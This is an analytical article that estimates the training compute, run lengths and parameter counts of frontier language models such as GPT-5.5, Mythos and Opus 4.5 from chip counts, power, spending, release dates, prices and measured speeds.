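| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
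| One company's total power | 1–2 gigawatts | Inferred, partly from an industry analyst's reported remarks |
| Power for the run | 300 megawatts | Inferred |
| Chips | 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 | Inferred from power per chip |
| Combined 8-bit peak | about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second | Inferred from chip counts and the makers' specifications |
| Pretraining duration | 3 months | Inferred (an assumption) |
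| Utilisation | 40% | Inferred (an assumption) |

Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so the calculation is:

4 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.9 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

None of the inputs come from Anthropic. Nesov says the result "probably" applies to Mythos 5 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly reached the same level.

Assuming 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic doubles the estimated total. Nesov assumes 8-bit because Nvidia's coming Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while earlier chips were only twice as fast. He takes this as a sign that Nvidia's customers have moved to 8-bit training. That is plausible, but it's indirect evidence about a model that Anthropic may have trained on Amazon's chips.

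His estimate for GPT-4.5 shows how much the number format matters. He assumes that 100,000 H100s ran for three months and gets 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is more than the highest figure calculated above, even though three months is at the short end of Epoch AI's range. The same run in 16-bit arithmetic would come to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the middle figure.

The power figure matters just as much, and nobody outside Anthropic can observe it. Ryan Greenblatt first guessed 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, then lowered that to about 5 × 10²⁶ after a similar calculation. He started from Project Rainier, a data-centre campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, which had about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips in November 2025. He assumed that a third of them trained Mythos for three months at 30% utilisation.

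Greenblatt assumed fewer chips than Nesov (167,000 rather than 300,000) and lower utilisation, which together explain the whole gap between their estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Rainier had about 700,000 chips by the end of 2025. With that number, Greenblatt's method gives 7 × 10²⁶. Either estimate could change by a factor of two and still be consistent with the known facts.

### How many chips each developer uses

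Nesov's range of 1 to 2 gigawatts per company fits the best public data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how many chips five developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
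| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is based on power figures the company stated. The interval for xAI is narrow because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, so Epoch AI has to guess how many go to the labs rather than to other work, such as choosing advertisements or, in Google's case, renting chips to customers.

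The estimate for Anthropic is based on weaker evidence. Its main input, 1.4 gigawatts of power, comes from a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI, as a competitor, had a reason to make Anthropic look small. Epoch AI allows for this by using a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

The estimate also relies on a guess about what share of Anthropic's chips are Trainium 2, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the total only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100 equivalents.

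Spending figures don't match the memo well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, although its power capacity in the memo is 74% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper. The Amazon sites are evidence that Anthropic's total is large. Epoch AI estimates that Rainier and a probable second site in Mississippi gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents, not counting the Nvidia and Google chips it rents elsewhere.

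### Capacity is not a training run

A fleet of this size could train many models at once. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs every month. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, could have performed 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations, about 20 times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably did not devote the whole fleet to training, because it also uses the chips to serve ChatGPT's users and run experiments.

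The difficulty remains when an estimator picks a smaller, more sensible cluster. One forum commenter assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4o in a single Goodyear building, on 32,000 H100s for three months, which gives about 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A critic objected that OpenAI was short of chips and would not have used so many on one model unless the result was clearly better. He thought it was a mistake to infer a model's compute from the budget its developer might have had at the time. Someone replied that Microsoft had over 150,000 H100s by the end of 2023, so it could spare 30,000 for OpenAI's main model. This is true, but it shows only that OpenAI could have made a run of that size.

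Financial accounts can show how much of a company's compute spending goes to training. Documents that OpenAI's investors received in September 2024 put its compute spending for that year at $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for serving users. They also listed $1 billion for research, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it added the full $2 billion to the training figure and estimated R&D compute spending at $5 billion. The figures for 2024 come from reports about the documents rather than a public statement by OpenAI, and they include a forecast for the last quarter.

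To estimate how much of this went into final runs, Epoch AI added up the training costs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025, allowing for the delay between training and release. It calculated GPT-4.5's cost from the number of chips, training days and hourly rate given above. For the other models, it started from rough ranges of training compute, some very wide. The range for the video generator Sora Turbo was 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

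The final runs came to about 10% of R&D compute spending. If OpenAI spreads research costs over four years instead of two, the share falls to about 7%.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later gave Epoch AI's researchers a chance to repeat the exercise with stated totals. Both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Because they also publish most of their models, outsiders can estimate the final runs much better than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found these shares:

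| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion (reported) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million (stated) | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million (stated) | 12.3% |

The researchers estimated each model's training cost by dividing its training compute by the chip's peak speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values, each time using the same price and utilisation for every model, since a company that pays a high price for one run probably pays a high price for the others too. Errors in the price therefore don't cancel out across models.

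The shares are less precise than the decimals suggest. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, similar to the other two. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Using the middle of the lower range makes the estimated cost of that stage about three times as high. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share is probably a little lower.

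Final runs also account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Experiments fail, wait for one another and leave chips idle, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. If final runs reach 35% utilisation and everything else reaches 20%, final runs that take up 10% of spending perform about 16% of the operations.

Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the frontier to spend a larger share of their money on final runs, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly conclude little from three companies. It is much more certain that final runs take a minority of the money, since this holds even at the top of these ranges.

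The shares give a rough check on Nesov's figure for Mythos. Running 200,000 H100s for three months at $2 an hour would cost about $880 million, or 13% of Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025. Research and training made up more than half of that bill, according to Epoch AI, so this run would have taken between 13% and 26% of R&D spending. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 together took less than 10% of its R&D spending. Nesov's estimate is therefore possible but looks somewhat high, unless Anthropic paid much less than $2 an hour or part of the run fell in 2026.

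### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

If final runs take only a small part of the budget, a developer can spend more on R&D while using less compute to train its newest model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI did this. According to press reports, OpenAI projected that its R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

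Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, then made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance, though it warns that the factor is based on limited data and varies between tests.

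OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable training problems, which take months to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was quicker to improve. It would also have been cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

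The article gives inconsistent costs for GPT-4.5. To illustrate the saving from the new methods, the text uses about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, compared with $20 million and $2 million with those methods. But according to a footnote to the same passage, GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million to train.

Epoch AI's own inputs for chips, days and price support the footnote. Combined as before, they give a middle value of about $390 million, with $200 million near the bottom of the range. The argument still holds because it depends on the ratio, and the new methods would cut the cost about ninefold even starting from $450 million.

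The argument explains why OpenAI could have used less compute for GPT-5 and had reasons to, but it includes no direct evidence about the training run, such as a chip count or duration. Nesov reaches the same conclusion in a different way. He thinks OpenAI built GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, which he estimates had about a third of GPT-4.5's pretraining compute. That is also an inference, so for now the conclusion is only probable.

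Estimates of training compute also depend on what they include. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, some of the larger model's compute should arguably count toward GPT-5's total. Epoch AI raises this possibility for models in general but does not settle it.

GPT-5 illustrates the risk of inferring compute from a version number. OpenAI's convention of a hundredfold increase in compute per full version would put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, that figure is at least seven times too high, based on the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also suspects that OpenAI originally planned to release GPT-4.5 as GPT-5. If so, OpenAI chose the number based on how good the model turned out to be, which makes it a poor guide to compute.

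### Did GPT-6 reverse the decline?

In the same article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute had been growing about tenfold every four months, so it would soon match pretraining compute, and further growth would then increase the total substantially. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. The main risk to the forecast was a shortage of good training data.

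GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it built the model with its largest training run ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI has given no compute figure, and Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or design in his interview with Stratechery.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the type of chip when he posted that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". Each NVLink72 rack holds 72 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) correctly refers to GPUs in its headline, but its text refers to 100,000 "server racks". That many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and draw about 15 gigawatts, nearly eight times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

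If the chips were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 253,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they would pass the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 after about a month, and the highest one, 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, after about nine weeks. Three months would give 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or twice that in 8-bit. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the real total depends on how much of the run OpenAI devoted to it. Still, these figures and OpenAI's description of the run as its largest make it very likely that Epoch AI's forecast was right.

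GPT-5.5 may have passed GPT-4.5 in training compute before Astra did, if Nesov's tentative estimate is correct. Brockman's remark implies that no OpenAI run before Astra used 200,000 H100s, which rules out one version of that estimate. But a run on slightly fewer than 100,000 Blackwell chips could have reached 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, so the estimate could still be right.

The old naming convention would give a much less plausible estimate for GPT-6, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, 100,000 GB200s would need about 30 years to perform that many operations.

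## Inferring how long a model trained

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.6 in August 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) credits the model with "a longer supplemental training run than Grok 4.5", meaning an extra stage before fine-tuning. The company gave no unit, so "longer" could mean more days, more chip-hours or more text. Variations on DeepSeek-V3's run, all at the same utilisation, show how these can come apart:

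| Version of the run | Days | Chip-hours | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 54 | 2.67 million | 14.8 trillion |
| Twice as many chips | 27 | 2.67 million | 14.8 trillion |
| Twice as many chips, twice as much text | 54 | 5.3 million | 29.6 trillion |
| Chips twice as fast | 27 | 1.3 million | 14.8 trillion |
| Twice the active parameters, half the text | 54 | 2.67 million | 7.4 trillion |

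Training duration is the number of days a model trained, and a longer run doesn't always use more compute. In a table of training times from Epoch AI, Falcon-180B trained for 180 days and Llama 3.1 405B for 89, but the Llama run used ten times as much compute.

### Has growth in duration already stopped?

Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier language-model training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Its sample contains 38 models with estimated training times that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of duration against publication date, then refitted it to random resamples of the data to get the interval. Across all notable AI models since 2010, excluding fine-tuned ones, growth is slower, at about 1.2-fold a year.

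The largest runs in Epoch AI's table look different. Six models in it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Published | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 104 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
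| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

If training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, a 95-day run in March 2023 would have become one of about 180 days by February 2025, but Grok 3 took half that. The growth since 2020 therefore seems to come mostly from the early years, when GPT-3 trained for only 15 days. There are only six models in the sample, and some of the durations are guesses. GPT-4's, for example, is the midpoint of the leaked 90 to 100 days. GPT-4.5 trained for somewhere between 90 and 165 days, which would fit either a flat trend or a rising one.

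The table ends in July 2025, before most of the models now being debated. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, still lists longer training as one of three sources of growth in training compute, alongside more chips and better chips. If training duration grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would account for about a fifth of the fivefold yearly growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

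### Why a run should end within about nine months

A developer can gain by delaying a training run, because chips get cheaper for the same performance and training methods improve. A run that starts later gets more from each dollar but has less time before the deadline. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) expresses this trade-off as a formula.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget, buys its chips at the start and must finish on date T. If the compute that the budget buys per unit of time grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that starts at T − L yields an amount proportional to

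L·e^(g(T−L)).

The derivative with respect to the run length L is (1 − gL)·e^(g(T−L)). It is positive when L is below 1/g and negative when L is above 1/g, so a run of length 1/g gives the most compute.

Epoch AI's later estimate adds two growth rates to get g. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, which adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 each year, which adds ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30. With g at 1.40, the best training length, 1/g, is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The best length would be 12 months if algorithms improved twofold a year, and less than 6 months if they improved sixfold. Epoch AI expects training runs, which have been getting longer, to reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August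 2025 to September 2029.

The penalty for missing the best length is small at first:

| Length of run | Yield compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Under the formula, a developer therefore has little reason to avoid a one-year run but a strong reason to avoid a two-year run. The formula also needs occasional updating. According to Epoch AI's November dashboard, chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, which would shorten the limit to 8.0 months.

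A developer that expects a bigger budget next year has another reason to wait, which lowers the limit in the 2022 analysis to 6.5 months at the growth rates used then. Epoch AI left budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run. A May 2026 addition to the analysis by Sevilla and colleagues shows that this doesn't fully remove the effect. A developer may have to fix its training method at the start, and if most of the chips arrive late, it loses little by starting later with a better method. With this effect included, the limit at the 2022 rates is 10.2 months, compared with 1.2 years when budgets stay constant. Solving the same equation with Epoch AI's newer rates for algorithms and chips, and with budgets growing 3.5 times a year like training costs, gives a little over six months, so a nine-month limit may be too high even under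 the model's assumptions.

### Do developers plan this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a study from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, found that developers mostly don't time their training runs as the earlier paper's formula predicts. The study tested 95 training runs that had enough data. On average, the chip designs were 2.5 years old, which roughly halved the performance per dollar. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so postponing a three-month run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. And developers keep their chips after a run, whereas the formula assigns the chips' whole price to one model.

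Developers that rent chips have an even stronger reason to depart from it. In principle, they should wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent an enormous number of chips. But a single run can use only so many chips efficiently, and cloud companies have a limited number to spare.

The study still found the longer limits plausible, because no run in its data exceeded six months. An Epoch AI researcher who replied to it also defended an upper limit of around a year. He thought that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. Developers who decide this way would tend to stop well short of the limit, as they did in the six large runs.

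Restarts make even a completed run hard to measure. The longest run in the 2023 study dated from 2019 and lasted 180 days. Epoch AI's table now gives 296 days for OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, which OpenAI described in 2019. Both figures probably refer to the same run, which OpenAI interrupted and rolled back several times. If so, 180 days would be the time spent training, and 296 days the time from the first day to the last.

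### Announced starts and finishes

Musk announces more training dates than any other developer, so his models are a good test of how reliable such dates are. On 17 September 2025 he wrote that Grok 5 would start training "in a few weeks", according to LatestLY's *Grok 5 Training To Begin Soon* (2025). Two months later, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* (2025) reported that the model was in training and due early in 2026. In November 2026 he was still promising it within months. xAI more likely started late, began again or replaced the planned model with another under the same name than spent over a year on one run, which is what the dates imply if taken literally.

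The dates for V9, the base of Grok 4.5, are more useful. In April 2026 Musk listed two models of V9's size as in training, and NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) reports that V9 finished training in late May. If V9 was one of the two, its run lasted at least several weeks. Grok 4.5 entered private beta on 28 June and was released publicly on 8 July, so treating the release date as the end of pretraining would add about six weeks to the estimate. The error would be larger for Grok 4.8. Musk expected its pretraining to finish in mid-September, but on 29 November the model was still in beta without a release date, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

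A cluster's opening date can limit how early a training run began. In January 2026, Musk declared xAI's newer site operational at 1 gigawatt, according to Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer*. If V9 trained only there and only after that announcement, its run lasted less than five months. But data centres open in stages, and a developer can start training on the first finished part or move a half-trained model from another site. Musk's date for the full gigawatt also looks early. Epoch AI's dashboard lists Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data centre, yet in November it still described the largest sites as "approaching a gigawatt".

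Chip suppliers' statements can be similarly unclear about which stages of training they cover. NVIDIA has written that GPT-5.3-Codex was trained entirely on its GB200 systems. If this includes pretraining, the run can't have begun before OpenAI had a GB200 cluster. If it refers only to later stages, the underlying model could be much older.

### Knowledge cutoffs and release gaps

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The training did not necessarily all take place in the four and a half to five months between those dates.

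This conclusion can be wrong in either direction. Pretraining may begin before the cutoff if the developer adds recent text during the run, or long after it if the developer spends months on filtering and trial runs once the data is collected. A developer can also train an old base model on newer text, which moves the cutoff without repeating the original run. Anthropic may have done this with Fable 5.2, which it released only five months after Fable 5, but the dates alone can't confirm it.

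A model can also have an old cutoff despite recent training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming teaches a model almost nothing about current events, however many months it takes. If Nesov is right that GPT-5.1 uses the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, which came out a year and a half earlier, OpenAI did a great deal of training that hardly affected the cutoff. A reader commenting on *The longest training run* predicted such reuse, arguing that companies in a race have strong incentives to build on models they have already trained.

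Gaps between releases are even weaker evidence of training time, because a large developer works on several models at once. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, notes that GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4, but OpenAI may not have trained it in six weeks.

A careful outsider misjudged the same release. In late March 2026, Altman told employees in a leaked memo that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud" and expected to have it in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. One forum commenter reasoned that GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, was unlikely to be Spud because so little time had passed. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified it as Spud, and the commenter corrected himself. OpenAI may have completed post-training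 in a month, or begun it on an unfinished version of the model. Pretraining may also have ended some weeks before the memo, which gives only the latest possible date.

### Sixteen days for GPT-5.5

In June 2026 a forum post put GPT-5.5's pretraining at just 16 days. Its author assumed a model of 5 trillion parameters, a number format for the arithmetic and a cluster of about 112,000 GB200 chips. Such a calculation sets the operation count equal to the hardware count and solves for time:

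time = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) / (chips × peak speed × utilisation).

The 5 trillion total parameters matter only through further assumptions about how many are active and how much text the model needs. The following set of inputs gives a result close to the post's:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 5 trillion | Inferred (an assumption) |
| Active parameters | 625 billion, one eighth of the total | Inferred (an assumption) |
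| Training tokens | 75 trillion, or 120 per active parameter | Inferred, by extending Llama 3's ratio to a sparser model |
| Chips | 112,000 GB200s | Inferred |
| Peak speed per chip | 5,000 trillion operations per second in 8-bit | Stated by the chip's maker; the use of 8-bit is an assumption |
| Utilisation | 40% | Inferred (an assumption) |

The run then needs 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations and takes 14.5 days. Changing one input at a time, while keeping the active share and the ratio of tokens to parameters unless the row says otherwise, gives:

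| Change | Pretraining duration |
|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 7 days |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 29 days |
| Utilisation of 55% | 11 days |
| Utilisation of 30% | 19 days |
| Half as many chips | 29 days |
| 2 trillion total parameters | 2.3 days |
| 10 trillion total parameters | 58 days |
| 1,200 tokens per active parameter | 145 days |

Utilisation matters least, because developers' published figures vary little. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists large runs from 2019 to 2025 with utilisation between 30% and 55%. Model size matters much more. If the ratio of training text to parameters is fixed, doubling the parameters also doubles the text, so the run takes four times as long.

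Nesov's tentative figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5.5 gives a different training time on the same hardware. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 112,000 GB200s would need 67 days.

The chip count is better supported than the other inputs, but it may apply to a stage of training other than pretraining. NVIDIA says that it and OpenAI brought up a cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs, which completed "multiple large-scale training runs". CalcSnippets, a minor website, reports that OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5 at its site in Abilene, Texas. However, a forum commenter who cites SemiAnalysis thinks that OpenAI used Abilene for the model's reinforcement learning and did the pretraining elsewhere. If so, the chip count of 112,000 can't be used to estimate how long pretraining took.

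The same commenter suggested that GPT-5.5 might use the same pretrained model as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained on H100s in 2024. Altman's memo is evidence against this, because it describes pretraining that had just finished in March 2026. But the memo gives no start date, so it is consistent with a run of either 16 days or three months.

A sixteen-day run is possible, but it would be a surprising choice, because every run above 10²⁵ FLOP in Epoch AI's table lasted at least 89 days, and a developer with so large a cluster could improve the model just by training longer.

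### Overtraining

Overtraining means deliberately training a model on more than the compute-optimal amount of text, usually to get more out of a smaller, cheaper model. In the Chinchilla formula, with a data exponent of 0.35, training on ten times as much text cuts the error due to limited data by about 55%. The error due to limited model size stays the same, so the returns gradually shrink.

Outsiders can rarely tell how far a developer has gone. A forum commenter illustrated this with a hypothetical GPT-5 of about 2 trillion total parameters, 260 billion of them active, trained on 100,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation:

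| | Compute-optimal | Overtrained tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 31 trillion | 310 trillion |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Pretraining duration | about 7 days | about 73 days |

He was answering people who inferred that GPT-5 had been cheap to train because it seemed small. He calculated that the total cost would have been between $700 million and $1 billion if OpenAI had then spent as much chip time on reinforcement learning as on pretraining the overtrained version. He considered 300 trillion tokens unlikely, though possible if OpenAI repeated its natural text up to five times.

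Both versions would cost the same to run and answer at the same speed. The overtrained one would perform better, but better data or more reinforcement learning could produce the same improvement.

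## Inferring size from price, speed and memory

What a model costs to run depends on its size but not on how long it was trained. To produce an answer, chips have to hold the model's parameters in memory, read them and do arithmetic with them. Customers can see the price of an answer and time how fast it arrives, and outsiders use both to estimate the number of parameters. They can also estimate how large a model could fit in the memory of the developer's machines.

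A model first processes all the tokens of the prompt together, then writes its answer one token at a time. To process the prompt, the chips load each parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. Each token needs about two operations per active parameter, as in the forward pass of training, so the cost of an input token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters. To write the answer, the chips have to load the parameters again for each new token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Total parameters determine how much memory the developer needs, because the router may pick any expert for the next token.

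### A speed limit from memory

AI chips keep a model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to each chip. To produce a token, they must read the parameters it uses and the stored context, usually called the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the earlier tokens in the conversation. They can't finish before the memory has delivered those bytes:

output tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

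DeepSeek-V3 is a good example because its size is public. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and can read from it at 38.4 terabytes per second. In an 8-bit format, each parameter takes one byte. For a single user with a short conversation, the chips read only the 37 billion active parameters, or 37 gigabytes, for each token. This limits the server to about 1,040 tokens per second.

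A real server would be much slower. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* divides the time for each pass through a model into arithmetic, memory reads, data transfer between chips and fixed delays. On an H100 server, combining results from all the chips takes at least 30 microseconds, however little data they exchange. DeepSeek-V3 needs two such exchanges in each of its 61 layers, which adds 3.7 milliseconds to the one millisecond spent reading memory and lowers the limit to about 215 tokens per second.

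### Why the limit is loose

Giving each user a whole server would be very expensive, so developers process many users' next tokens together in a batch. The chips then read each parameter once for the whole batch. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, says in a blackboard lecture (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*) that serving users without batching can cost a thousand times as much per token.

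Batching also makes the speed of a busy mixture-of-experts service depend more on the model's total parameters than on its active ones. One token uses only nine of the 257 experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer, but a batch of 100 tokens will use about 96% of them if the router spreads its choices evenly. The chips then have to read nearly all 671 billion parameters on every pass, which lowers the limit on the H200 server to 57 tokens per second.

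Pope calculates the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters:

batch size ≈ 300 × total parameters / active parameters.

The 300 is roughly the number of multiplications a chip can do in the time it takes to read one parameter, and Pope says it has changed little between chip generations. He uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek's model, which gives a batch of about 2,400 users, but the published parameter counts give a ratio of 18 and a batch of about 5,400.

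Developers can serve a model faster, at a higher cost per token, by using smaller batches. Some coding tools offer "fast modes" that deliver tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, and in the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture Pope attributes most of this to smaller batches. An outsider who timed a fast mode, thinking it was the standard one, would underestimate the model's size.

Mistaking a fast mode for the normal one could distort a size estimate by more than the difference in speed. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) describes a search over batch sizes and ways of splitting a model across chips to find the fastest service at each cost. Epoch AI summarises one result as a rough rule that a dense model's speed falls with the square root of its size. Under that rule, the mistake would make a model look about six times too small.

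Lower-precision numbers loosen the limit further. A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte, so the chips can read twice as many parameters in the same time as they could at 8 bits. Speculative decoding also loosens the limit. It uses a process that needs little compute to guess several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI found that this can double the speed without raising the cost. If the developer used 4 bits and got two tokens per pass, an outsider who assumed 8 bits and one token would underestimate the size by a factor of four.

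An anonymous calculation posted online shows how much size estimates depend on these settings. It uses speeds on Amazon's Bedrock service of 1,748 tokens per second for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, and 57 for Claude Opus 4.5. Assuming the same memory bandwidth for both, the calculation puts Opus 4.5's active parameters at about 80 gigabytes, which is 155 billion parameters at 4 bits each or 78 billion at 8 bits each.

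If the chips read every expert on each pass, the comparison applies to total parameters instead. The smaller model has 117 billion, so Opus 4.5 would have about 3.6 trillion if each is stored in 4 bits. The square-root rule would make Opus 4.5 more than 900 times as large as the smaller one, which is hard to believe. Amazon probably runs the two models on different numbers of chips and with different batches, so their speeds can't be compared this directly.

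Measured speeds may even reflect the hardware more than the model. Pope says a pass often takes about 20 milliseconds because that is how long a chip needs to read its whole memory once. Developers fill the memory with parameters and KV caches, and give a larger model more chips. Two models of very different sizes can therefore both produce about 50 tokens per second.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* measured Opus 4.6 at 41.9 to 44.7 tokens per second on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic's own service. Those companies probably don't all use the same chips, so the similar speeds may reflect a common target.

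### How Epoch AI sized GPT-4o

The best-known estimate from price and speed dates from December 2024. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, compared GPT-4o with OpenAI's earlier models:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100–150 |

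Erdil then used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate how fast and cheaply H200s, at $3 an hour each, could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it. He found that a model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to match GPT-4o's speed comfortably and leave OpenAI a profit. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is about 200 billion, and he warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

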